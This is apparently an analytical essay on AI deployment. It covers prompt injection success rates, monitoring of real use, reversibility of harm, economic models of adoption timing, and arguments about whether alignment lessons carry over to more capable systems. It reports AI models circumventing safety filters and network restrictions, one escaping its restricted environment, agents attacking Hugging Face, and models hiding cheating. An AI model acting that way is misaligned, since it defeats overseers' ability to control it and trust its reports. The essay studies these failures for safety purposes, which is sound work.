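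Finding more attacks doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four tests. They suspect that the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The study was small, but it gives good reason not to judge a developer's safety testing only by the number of attacks found.

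### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates have fallen quickly in 2026, at least in the tests that developers publish. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark that the company built with Gray Swan, other developers and British and American government institutes. Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% against the previous model, Opus 4.8.

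Anthropic also tested its models against attackers who adapted their methods. The table gives the results with extended reasoning on. The safeguards are separate programs that check what the model reads and, in the browsing test, block dangerous actions.

| Task, with attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Opus 5, no safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Opus 5, with safeguards: attempts that succeeded | Opus 5, with safeguards: scenarios broken at least once |
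|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (200) | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen (200) | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web (10) | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The last column is the least reassuring. Only 0.18% of attempts on the protected coding agent succeeded, but a persistent attacker still got through in a tenth of the scenarios. The browsing result is much better, with no failures in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, though, by the rule of three that result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

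Anthropic argues that these tests favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and are more likely to be detected if they try repeatedly. That seems right, but the attacking tool in the coding test had learned from earlier models, and one that had learned from Opus 5 itself might do better.

In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based test succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Five months later, the equivalent figure for Opus 5 was one scenario in 14, about 7%, though the tests may have changed in between. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared, so resistance to one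 kind of misuse doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

A more powerful model isn't necessarily harder to trick. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5. In coding, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded only 0.45% of the time, so a buyer who looked only at that result could not have predicted how the model would do in a browser.

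Other companies' models did worse than Anthropic's in a comparison that Anthropic ran. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an interest in the result, although it tested its own models without added safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% for OpenAI's newer Astra may come from different attacks, so it may not be comparable.

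A single attack on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attacks were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The actual figure was about half that, presumably because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. An attacker who can find the easy scenarios would succeed more often than average.

Buyers struggle to compare products because developers publish such different information. In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for four kinds of task and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

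There is some evidence that developers improve their safeguards after release. Anthropic released an early version of a browser extension and later strengthened its safeguards. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with the new ones. The old safeguards would therefore have given this model almost no protection. These results don't show whether the improvement came from watching users or from laboratory work that Anthropic could have finished before release.

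### Conditions for use, or a block

Since nobody can remove prompt injection, most practical advice is about limiting what a hijacked system could do. David C recommends that designers assume an attacker can control the model and consider the worst the attacker could do with the model's tools. Ordinary software that the model can't override should set the limits. He favours a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads something from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party.

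The appliance company follows this rule if a clerk approves refunds and the assistant has no access to passwords or other customers' records. The company should also log what the assistant tries to do, because an attacker will probably fail several times before succeeding.

OpenAI similarly advises Atlas users to let the agent work without being logged in to their accounts whenever possible, to check carefully before confirming a purchase or an email, and to give it specific tasks. Telling an agent to read the user's email and do whatever is necessary is riskier, because a broad request makes it easier for a hidden instruction to influence the agent. This advice leaves much of the work to the user, though part of the appeal of an agent is not having to supervise it.

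Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* reports that the consultancy Gartner recommends blocking AI browsers until companies can adequately manage the risks. Gartner objected that the default settings put convenience before security. It also worried about mistaken purchases, stolen passwords, and employees who might get the browser to complete their security training. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now* quotes Gartner's analysts as telling heads of security to block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future".

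The two kinds of advice can be reconciled. An AI browser that is logged in to an employee's email and the company's bank can read private data and text from strangers, and can act on the employee's behalf. That breaks nearly every condition David C proposes, and he says a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. Blocking such a browser is reasonable until someone can restrict it, but the same argument doesn't apply to an assistant that drafts letters and has access to nothing else.

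Attack success rates have fallen a great deal since Gartner gave its advice in December 2025. Whether they have fallen far enough depends on how many agents encounter an attack. Anthropic notes that one malicious passage on a public page can affect every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a passage that works 0.2% of the time, it will hijack about 20 of them. That may be tolerable if the agents can only summarise the page, but not if they can make bank transfers.

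### What monitoring finds across many conversations

A single incident shows that a failure can happen, but a developer also needs to look at a large amount of real use to learn how common the failure is and whether it is becoming more common.

Anthropic used Opus 5 inside the company before releasing it. Automated monitoring found that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. In these cases, the model was trying to finish its user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions or long-term deception. OpenAI's account of its long-running model contains more striking incidents but no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how often that model misbehaved.

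A rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 1,000 attempts across 10 million outputs. Some of the records Anthropic monitored came from tests, so the rate doesn't reflect only ordinary work.

Monitoring can also find failures that users have no way of reporting. In one case, Opus 5 opened a web page using a method its instructions prohibited and didn't tell the user, who presumably got a satisfactory answer and had no reason to complain. Users would also have had little reason to report the calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT.

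People who tried Opus 5 before its release complained that it made confident claims without support and then retracted them theatrically. Some outside testers also found that it did less than they had asked. Anthropic says that some of this feedback did not match its own measurements. A developer that collected only complaints, or only automated measurements, would have missed some of the evidence.

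Widespread use can also reveal changes in what people want from a system. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. No test of the model could have revealed this, because the change was in the users. The change also made sycophancy more dangerous, since flattery does more harm to someone asking whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking for a recipe.

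A system's effects on society are much harder to determine. In 2022 OpenAI knew that GPT-3 had made some copywriters much more productive and had sometimes contributed to job losses, but it didn't know the net effect. Its internal attempts to measure social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". Although the company could see what its customers asked GPT-3 to write, it couldn't see what happened to the people who had previously done that writing.

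Outsiders usually have to trust the developer's summary of what its monitoring found. Anthropic tried an unusual check on its summary in the Opus 5 system card. It gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the alignment section. Mythos 5 found the draft honest overall, but judged that it understated the company's measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later withdrew them. Anthropic revised the section before publication.

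## Whether harm can be reversed, and what that implies for timing

The argument for deploying AI systems while studying them assumes that harm in the meantime is limited and reversible. Developers can often show that they can switch a product off, but this doesn't show that they can undo its effects or that people could manage without it. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not take back the advice that version had already given.

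### Four things that may be irreversible

Harm can continue after the product that caused it is withdrawn. Michigan eventually cleared Brian Russell of benefit fraud, but this didn't undo his bankruptcy. How much of the harm can be repaired depends mostly on the product's task. The appliance company can refund a customer if its assistant overcharges her by £50, but it can't make her address secret again if the assistant reveals it to a violent former husband.

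A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Harm doesn't automatically follow, but the developer gives up the chance to correct a mistake. If somebody later finds a way around the model's safeguards, the developer can fix its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

Society can also come to depend on a system. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even once they are known to harm learning. Although the developer could switch the chatbot off in a minute, by then teachers may have rebuilt their courses around it, and some pupils may never have written an essay without it.

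Finally, people may lose control of a system and be unable to stop it. OpenAI could still pause its long-running model after the model escaped its restricted environment. If nobody could pause a system, the usual remedies of withdrawing and repairing it would be unavailable, and some researchers think such a failure in a very capable system would be irreversible.

These can occur separately. A developer may have complete control over a chatbot and still be unable to help someone who stopped taking her medicine on its advice. So when a company calls a deployment reversible, it helps to ask which of the four it means.

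### Collingridge's dilemma

Dependence on a technology is especially hard to deal with because it grows while people are still learning about its effects. Van de Poel took this problem as his starting point. It is known as Collingridge's dilemma, and it holds that a technology is easy to change only while its effects are unknown.

Suppose the appliance company's assistant wrongly rejects some complaints about products under warranty. In the first month, the company could switch back to clerks within an afternoon, but nobody has seen enough complaints to notice the fault. Three years later, the pattern is obvious, but the clerks who knew how to do the job have left.

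The dilemma also applies to the design of AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, warns that by the time harms appear, the dominant design may be so far ahead that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. His example is nuclear power, where military priorities shaped early design choices that might have been different if safety and efficiency had come first. He suggests funding neglected designs now so that regulators will have an alternative to switch to.

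Both supporters and opponents of early deployment can cite Collingridge. Supporters can argue that waiting prolongs our ignorance, because only use reveals a technology's effects. Opponents can reply that people come to depend on a technology once they use it, so deploying early loses the chance to change course. Economists have tried to work out which consideration should carry more weight, and their answers depend heavily on how they think people learn.

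### If use brings the information

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, compares two ways of learning about harms in a model with two periods, such as this year and next year. Learning by use happens through real adoption, so more use brings more information. Lab learning happens through research and the passage of time, without adoption.

A single planner decides how widely society adopts AI each year, from not at all (0) to everywhere (1). Full adoption brings a yearly benefit of b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and full adoption also causes yearly damage of d. The damage is greater than the benefit, so the planner would stop adoption if she knew AI was harmful. A benefit next year is worth δ times as much as the same benefit today, where δ is less than 1.

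If the planner learns nothing between the two years, adoption is worth b − μd a year on average. She should adopt if

μ ≤ b/d.

Now suppose that she learns by use. If AI is harmful, her chance of discovering it in the first year equals the level of adoption. Adopting AI in a tenth of the economy would reveal a real harm one time in ten, and adopting it everywhere would reveal it for certain. If she can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is worth

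b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The last term is the expected benefit next year. With probability 1 − μ AI turns out to be safe and she keeps it, and otherwise she withdraws it and gets nothing. The total is positive or zero if

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

In the January 2024 draft of the article, the denominator of this fraction is d − δb, which does not follow from the draft's own payoff. The error makes early adoption look much safer than it is.

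Suppose b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 0.3, so there is a 30% chance that AI does four times as much damage as good. Without learning, the planner should not adopt, because 30% is above the limit of 25% (1/4). Learning by use raises the limit to about 39% (1.9/4.9). Full adoption then loses an average of 0.2 in the first year (1 − 1.2) but gains 0.63 from the second (0.9 × 0.7), for a total of 0.43, so the expected loss this year is worth accepting to find out whether AI is safe. The draft's formula would have put the limit at 61%, where full adoption would lose about 1.1 on average.

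The answer reverses if adoption is permanent. The planner still learns the truth after a year but can't act on it. She loses 0.2 in the first year and 0.18 in the second, so adopting is worth −0.38.

She could adopt AI in only part of the economy. If she adopts a share x this year, and everywhere next year if no harm appears, her expected payoff is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

This is highest when

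x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

or at full adoption if that comes to more than 1. In the example, the best share is about 38%, but even that loses 0.07, so she should adopt nothing. The draft has a different formula for the best share and recommends partial adoption at probabilities of harm up to 33%. With these numbers, its payoff supports partial adoption only up to about 28.6%.

| What the planner can do | Adopt everywhere now | Adopt in part of the economy now | Adopt nothing now |
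|---|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing | μ up to 25% | Never | μ above 25% |
| She learns by use and can withdraw AI | μ up to 39% | Never | μ above 39% |
| She learns by use but cannot withdraw AI | μ up to 15% | μ from 15% to 28.6% | μ above 28.6% |

The best share is still about 41% just below the 28.6% limit and drops to zero just above it. A very small trial is useless in this model because it reveals too little to change the planner's decision.

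### The difference between withdrawal and repair

In Gans's model, "reversible" means that the planner can stop using AI, but she can't undo the first year's damage, which still counts in the value of adopting. That definition is reasonable for damage that ends when the product is withdrawn, such as bad search results, but not for lasting injuries. If the people AI harms in the first year suffer just as much in the second, even after the planner withdraws it, the expected loss grows by 1.08 (0.9 × 0.3 × 4) and the value of adopting falls from 0.43 to −0.65.

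It is rarely certain whether a deployed AI system could be withdrawn. Acemoglu and Lensman give each industry a probability, η, of being unable to stop using a technology after adopting it. Adding this to Gans's example makes full adoption worth 0.43 − 0.81η, which is positive if η is below about 53%. If a planner thinks schools would have a 20% chance of getting stuck with a harmful chatbot, full adoption is worth 0.27 and the planner should go ahead. At 70%, it is worth −0.14 and the planner should not.

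This also gives a value for keeping the old system available. Cutting the chance of getting stuck from 50% to 10% would raise the value of adopting by 0.32, nearly a third of a full year's benefit. To reduce that chance, the appliance company might keep two clerks in practice for a year, or make sure it can export its records to another supplier. In a 2024 commentary, Gans likewise recommended small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, and reforms to make AI adoption more reversible.

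Society can also prepare for harms that it could not repair later. Gans worries that somebody might use AI to forge historical documents until nobody can tell which are real. He suggests storing existing records in a digital library, with timestamps that nobody can alter, so that people could check whether a supposedly old record existed before the forgeries. This check would work only if somebody built the library before the forgeries began.

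### If research brings the information

In the lab-learning version of the model, the planner can wait for a year while researchers look for harms. If AI is harmful, they discover it with probability λ. Waiting and then adopting if they find nothing is worth

δ(b − μd + μλ(d − b)),

which in the example is 0.9(0.9λ − 0.2). If researchers would catch a real harm half the time, waiting is worth about 0.23. That is less than the 0.43 from deploying at once with the option to withdraw. Waiting is the better choice only if λ is above about 0.75.

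If the planner can't withdraw AI, much less effective research is enough to justify waiting. Deploying immediately then loses 0.38, so waiting is better even if researchers find nothing. Adopting next year is better than never adopting if λ is above about 0.22. Research too weak to justify delaying a hosted chatbot could therefore justify delaying the publication of a model's weights.

This comparison assumes that widespread use would certainly reveal a real harm, but deployers can miss failures, especially ones that please their users. Suppose a real harm would be discovered after release with probability s, either through use or through continued research. Deploying with the option to withdraw is then worth 0.81s − 0.38. If research is good enough to make waiting worthwhile, deploying beats waiting only if s is at least 25 percentage points higher than λ. In this example, then, use has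 to add about 25 percentage points to the chance of catching a real harm.

Some harms may be discoverable only after release. Gans thinks laboratory studies work well when a product behaves the same way outside the lab, as many physical products do, and less well when AI interacts with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm may seem innocuous until everyone uses it and their behaviour changes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, goes further. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". This can't be true of every risk, since a test would probably have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update.

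The table below shows Gans's results for the first year. An optimist is a planner who would adopt AI without learning anything (μ below b/d), and a pessimist is one who would not.

| Kind of learning | If society can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Speeds up adoption | Slows optimists down, and may speed pessimists up |
| Lab learning | Makes no difference | Slows optimists down, and makes no difference to pessimists |

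For example, an optimist who thinks there is a 20% chance of harm would adopt AI everywhere if she could learn nothing from using it. If she can learn from use but can't reverse adoption, she should start with about 69% of the economy. A mild pessimist who puts the chance at 27% would otherwise adopt nothing, but should start with about 45% to learn more. By the corrected calculations, a pessimist who puts it at 30% should adopt nothing, even if she could learn from use.

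Lab learning makes no difference to whether a pessimist adopts AI in the first year, but it can persuade her to adopt it the next year when she otherwise never would have.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, says that if only real use can reveal harms, there is no reason to delay adoption and a new reason to accelerate it. This claim is too strong. It holds in Gans's model when society can reverse adoption, but an optimist who can't reverse it should slow down even if use is her only source of information. The abstract of the published article (Gans 2025) says more cautiously that learning by use "generally favours" acceleration and that reversibility strengthens the case.

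### Small trials

The case for deploying everywhere also depends on information growing in proportion to use. Guerreiro and colleagues make a different assumption in a model of beta testing, in which a developer gives a product to a limited group before deciding on a full release. The chance that a test with n users produces useful information is

(n/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is less than 1. Suppose κ is a million and α is 0.5. A test with 10,000 users, or 1% of a million, has a 10% chance of producing information, and a test with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Early users therefore teach the developer more than later ones.

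Learning from a small trial could change the best policy in Gans's example. If a trial in 1% of the economy were certain to reveal whether AI is harmful, it would involve almost no loss and be worth about 0.63, compared with 0.43 for deploying everywhere. Even if AI could never be withdrawn from that 1%, the trial would still be worth about 0.62. A small trial would then be the best policy, even for a product the developer could easily withdraw.

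Small trials can miss rare failures and effects on a whole profession, so whether one is enough depends on the harm. A supporter of immediate wide release therefore needs to name a serious harm that only wide release would reveal and explain how society would recover from it.

Guerreiro and colleagues also allow for harms that look different in the short run and the long run, so a trial may leave some uncertainty no matter how many people take part. They see Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the trials they have in mind. They say people had often thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society.

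### If time alone brings the information

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a much more cautious conclusion than Gans, largely because they assume that people learn about AI's dangers over time, however little they use it. They argue that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

In one model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster happens at a random time, and some of the industries that have switched can't go back. Each year without a disaster lowers the odds that one will ever happen by a constant proportion.

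One model assumes a 20% initial chance that a new technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, so the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. In a disaster, industries using the technology suffer damage worth between one and five times their output, and half of them cannot stop using it.

The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology's quality grows by 2.6% a year and the old one's by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. The paper's formula implies that no industry should switch for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good, so society loses little by waiting at first. An AI system that is already much better than what it replaces would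 justify an earlier start.

Full adoption should take longer if the new technology improves faster. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth puts more of its value in the distant future, so a delay of a few years matters less. This holds only if the potential damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the industry's output, faster improvement is a reason for more adoption.

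The figures are not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the conclusions depend on their assumptions. The assumption about learning is hard to reconcile with their own example of schools. If no school used chatbots for 20 years, people would probably learn little about their long-term effects on pupils. The assumption is much more convincing for dangers such as help with weapons, which experts can study without giving millions of people access. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn about misuse or safe use from early adoption, and leave this to future research.

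Their account of companies' incentives doesn't depend on how people learn. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. In one of their examples, an industry whose use of AI could do damage worth four times its output bears only half of that damage. Industries may also adopt AI in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so they might be among the first to adopt AI when they should be among the last.

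A tax could correct the timing of AI adoption if regulators could set a different rate for each industry, which would require detailed knowledge of the damage. A single rate can't correct the order in which industries adopt AI, because it doesn't distinguish industries where the harm would fall on society from those where it would fall only on the industry itself. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest that regulators could let low-risk industries choose freely and keep AI out of the riskiest ones until a disaster looks less likely.

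### A speed limit that responds to news

We learn about a technology both by using it and as time passes, and some harms become apparent only with both. If doctors lose the ability to read scans unaided, a hospital will notice only after many of them have relied on AI for several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model and allows for side effects that appear only after enough time at a large enough scale.

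In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear some of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period. The company can choose any scale up to the cap. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. The cap can rise after good news and stays the same after bad news. It never falls, because they assume in their model that nobody can reverse the technology.

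A regulator might allow a new AI medical assistant 1,000 patients in its first six months. If nothing serious goes wrong, it might allow 10,000 in the next six. If the assistant starts giving patients dangerous advice, the limit stays at 1,000 until somebody understands why. This is close to staged release with conditions, although a regulator could also withdraw a hosted product.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy has the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator doesn't know what the company is learning or exactly how much it cares about harm. The company may have private information that makes it go slower than the cap. Because the company is keener to expand than society is, any information that makes it slow down would also make society want it to slow down. The regulator doesn't need to know that information, as long as the rules let the company slow down.

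They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon. Under some other rules, a company could push ahead because it expects the regulator to drop those rules eventually.

In an extension of the model, waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer, for example by developing better safeguards or passing laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a harmful technology is harder to fix once it is widely used, so a year of research may achieve more before that point than after it.

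None of this establishes what the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They think the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

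### Rivals, secrets and extinction

All three models leave out competition between AI developers. Gans models a single planner, Koh and Sanguanmoo model a single company, and Acemoglu and Lensman model companies in separate industries. A real developer that waits may lose its customers to a competitor that doesn't.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model rival companies and find that competition can make them deploy too early or too late. They deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. They may deploy too late when each hopes to learn from another's experiments without taking the risk itself. Gans notes a similar problem between countries, since each has less reason to go first if it can learn from the others' adoption. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed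 over safety* describes another new model, in which companies race to develop very capable AI.

The risk of waiting too long is easy to overlook, but it seems smaller for AI at present. Several companies have released competing chatbots in quick succession, which suggests that they aren't all waiting for someone else to go first.

Companies may also know things that regulators don't. Gans leaves this out, as do Acemoglu and Lensman, but Koh and Sanguanmoo make it central. Guerreiro and colleagues study a related problem, in which developers are more optimistic about the risks than everyone else and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. A tax on harm then fails to produce the right amount of testing, because a developer that is sure its product is harmless expects to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator decide whether a product needs a trial, then use the results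 to approve or withdraw it.

This policy works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, but in the model the trial's results are public. A developer that ran its own trial and concealed the bad results could defeat the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit has a similar weakness. In their model, the company may know more than the regulator, but it can't reduce what the regulator learns. Real companies control most of the records of how people use their products, so before relying on either policy, a regulator would need access to those records or outside evaluators who can publish their findings.

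None of the three main models deals properly with extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman trade damage against output at a fixed rate, and they acknowledge that this may be wrong for existential risk. They point to a model by Chad Jones in which AI speeds up economic growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether society should use the AI depends heavily on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much consumption can improve their lives. If there is a limit, even very fast growth adds little for people who are already comfortable, so it can't justify much risk of extinction. However, nobody in Jones's model learns about the risk over time.

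Extinction would also remove the main advantage of learning by use. In Gans's example, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first year because she can apply that year's lessons in the second. If the harm kills everyone, there is no second year, so she could learn only from smaller, earlier failures, and only if they resembled the fatal one.

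## Whether lessons from today's systems hold for more capable ones

Smaller failures can teach people how to avoid a fatal one only if the lessons carry over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones. The appliance company has a mild version of this problem whenever it changes models. A fix that stops its current assistant from promising refunds that don't exist may not work on the replacement. If the fix fails, the company loses some money and tries again. Some researchers think AI will eventually become so capable that people won't be able to try again after a failure.

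### The argument from one critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He and Nate Soares, the institute's president, presented it to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It has roughly five premises:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system that doesn't care whether people live could kill everyone.
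2. Nobody could correct that failure afterwards.
3. Developers can safely test their methods of controlling AI only on systems below that level.
4. More capable systems have new options and new ways of behaving, so a method that worked below the level may fail above it.
5. Somebody will build such a system before long.

If all five are true, the methods have to work the first time anyone uses them on a system that dangerous.

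Developers usually correct a model by letting it make mistakes and training it not to repeat them. They can't do this with a mistake that would kill them. They have to train systems too weak to be dangerous, then rely on the good behaviour persisting in systems capable enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from today's systems will hold for more capable ones, partly because some problems may not exist in weaker systems. His example is a model that behaves well in order to deceive its makers, which takes a fair amount of ability. He guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the order in which the problems of superintelligence appear, so around half of them would appear only after it, though nobody has a list of the problems to count. He also expects some problems to return after a first patch has suppressed them.

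*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a more careful version of the point, which is that anyone who applies results from a weaker mind to a stronger one is relying on an "untested theory" of how minds change in between. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the example of a model that tries to escape from a laboratory. Today such a model isn't close to succeeding, so researchers can watch it fail, but they couldn't count on a much smarter model failing.

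The argument is less absolute than the book's title suggests. Yudkowsky says he would accept a very powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks researchers could solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited attempts.

Reviewers have questioned several of the book's premises. Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The premise that somebody will build one soon is partly a prediction about politics. In 2022, Yudkowsky expected that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If so, restraint by one company would be nearly useless. A treaty that governments could enforce would change that.

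In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that nothing could prove the book's case wrong. The objection is partly fair, because nobody could run the decisive experiment and then report a bad result. But researchers can test a smaller version of the fourth premise now. If fixes regularly stop working when one existing model replaces another, we have reason to expect them to fail over a larger jump in capability.

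### When trial and error breaks down

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the conditions in which engineers can't rely on their usual method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He reasons that if this method works for AI, people will probably survive anyway, so anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. His argument is about where to put research effort and doesn't show that those cases are likely.

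Some failures stay hidden for years, as the harm from leaded petrol did. The petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth argues that nobody could have found its problems in a laboratory, because the test would have had to run for decades on a large scale. This example is a problem for both sides of the dispute about deployment, because a year of laboratory research before release would have missed the harm, and use revealed it only after lead had damaged a great many people.

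Failures may also appear suddenly. A developer might begin a training run on Friday with a model that can't escape its test environment and have one on Monday that can. If the change is abrupt enough, the developer has no intermediate model to learn from. OpenAI believes in a continuous world, so it is betting that this won't happen.

The correction process can itself reward failures. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers when fewer error messages reach his screen. The programmers learn to stop the software from reporting errors, but customers still have the same problems. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings, similarly removes faults that the raters notice and favours faults that they miss.

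The flattering update to GPT-4o supports this worry, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval. But trial and error didn't fail completely, because some users complained about the behavior that others had rewarded. Most correction processes catch some failures and miss others, so Wentworth's division between worlds where they work and worlds where they fail is too sharp.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says that when developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Developers would then see less cheating whether or not the training had worked.

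### What developers can learn beforehand

Developers can have only one critical try and still learn beforehand, just as a pilot has many lessons before her first solo flight. Yudkowsky accepts that they can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. To answer him, a critic has to show that the remaining gap between those systems and more capable ones is small enough to cross safely.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he expected current methods to be enough. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that he thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still be fine, because no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He argues that new models need too much capital for that, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been very smooth. Jan Leike, who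 leads Anthropic's alignment science team, similarly argues that the company can develop its safeguards step by step along with its models.

This is a serious objection, but smooth progress doesn't rule out a critical level. A prisoner who gets slightly better at picking locks every day still escapes on one particular day. The guards' chances of stopping him depend on whether they notice his earlier attempts and change the locks in time.

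The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a warning of this kind. Nobody lost control permanently, and researchers could study what had happened, as Garriga-Alonso would have predicted. Christiano draws a darker lesson. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, and that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over fully and a view of humans as obstacles. It is hard to know how many more such attacks people could learn from before one led to a takeover.

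Another reply is that researchers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them to appear in deployed systems. They do this with "model organisms", a term biologists use for fruit flies and other species that are convenient to study. A researcher might train a small model to hide its goals, then check which methods detect or remove the deception. Transformer notes that many early demonstrations of misalignment came from this kind of research.

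Yudkowsky answers that the method works only if researchers can predict which problems will appear later, produce those problems in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one. If each step has an 80% chance of success, they would deal with a given problem about 51% of the time (0.8³). If there were ten independent problems, any of which would be fatal if unsolved, the chance of dealing with all ten would be about one in 800. The problems probably aren't independent, since a good method of detecting deception might reveal several of them at once. But the calculation shows why a long list of successful experiments could still leave a large risk.

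Even if provoking failures works very well, that only supports doing research on current models, which doesn't require selling them. A developer can train a deceptive model and study it for a year without releasing it to customers. Defending deployment on these grounds requires the further claim that customer use would reveal failures the researchers hadn't thought to provoke.

Developers can also raise the stakes in small steps, so that each new model differs only slightly from one they have already tested. How much this helps depends on how the risk changes with the size of the step. Suppose developers mean to go a distance D beyond the last harmless system, in n equal steps. If the chance of a fatal surprise is proportional to the length of a step, the steps add up to roughly

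n × k × (D/n) = kD,

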